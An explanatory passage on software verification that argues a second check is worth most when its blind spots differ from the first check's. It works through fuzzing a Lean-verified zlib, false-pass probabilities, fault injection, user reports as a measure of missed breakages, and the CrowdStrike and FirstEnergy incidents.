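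A reviewer can also test a specification by turning it into a small program and running it on answers known to be right and wrong. In the example of the largest number, the specification would accept 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, so the reviewer would learn that it is too weak before anyone spends time on a proof.

### Who checks the checker?

Each of these methods adds another thing that can fail. The program that waits for the constant alert may be down, the file of forty zeros may be out of date, and the kernel of a proof system may have a bug. Adding more checks of checks can't remove this problem, but the last check doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its failures show up in another check that fails for different reasons.

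For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib, a compression library, that had been verified in Lean, a proof system similar to Rocq. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. Fuzzing is generally weaker than proof because it only tries samples, but it runs the real program together with everything it depends on. Proof checkers can also be tested against each other. Lean (2026) notes in a presentation that when independently written kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

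The benefit of a second check depends on how often it misses the same breakages as the first. The chance that both miss a breakage is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose each check has a false-pass rate of 10%.

| Relation between the checks | Second check misses, among breakages the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Partly the same blind spot | 50% | 5% |
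| The same blind spot | 100% | 10% |

A second check that misses many breakages can be more useful than a more accurate one that misses the same breakages as the first, as long as its misses are independent of the first check's. If the first check misses 10% of breakages, adding such a check with a 40% miss rate would reduce the share that both miss to 4%.

Full independence is hard to get because some breakages are difficult for every check to catch. Suppose one breakage in eight is subtle, and each of two checks misses 80% of the subtle ones and none of the others. Each check then misses 10% of all breakages. Even if each check misses subtle breakages at random, independently of the other, 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/8, or 8%, of all breakages will get past both, instead of the 1% that full independence would give.

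Fault injection can reveal whether two checks miss the same faults. If two independent checks each miss 10 of 100 injected faults, about one fault should get past both. If eight get past both, the team should look for a different kind of check before adding a third of the same kind.

Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different data, run on different machines and come from different people. The card company's figures are useful to the sales company because they don't pass through the sales company's database. By contrast, CrowdStrike's automated test cases and its early rules files both had only a wildcard in the 21st field, so neither could reveal that the sensor supplied only 20 values. The same problem arises when one AI model writes a program, its tests and its specification, since a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. Adding a second model may not be enough.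 Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by AI.

Users' reports are one of the more independent checks, because users need the target function and rarely know what the monitors measure. Operators can use these reports to estimate how much their checks miss. If users report 20 breakages in a year and the checks detected 12 of them, the checks missed 40%. The true rate for all breakages may be lower, because users never see the ones that staff repair quickly. It may also be higher, because the estimate leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, such as a broken backup that no one has tried to restore.

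Reports also come after the damage has begun, and they help only if staff take them seriously when every check is passing. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a neighboring utility's call about a line because no alarm had gone off. It would have been better to treat the call as a known-bad case and ask why the alarm program had missed it.
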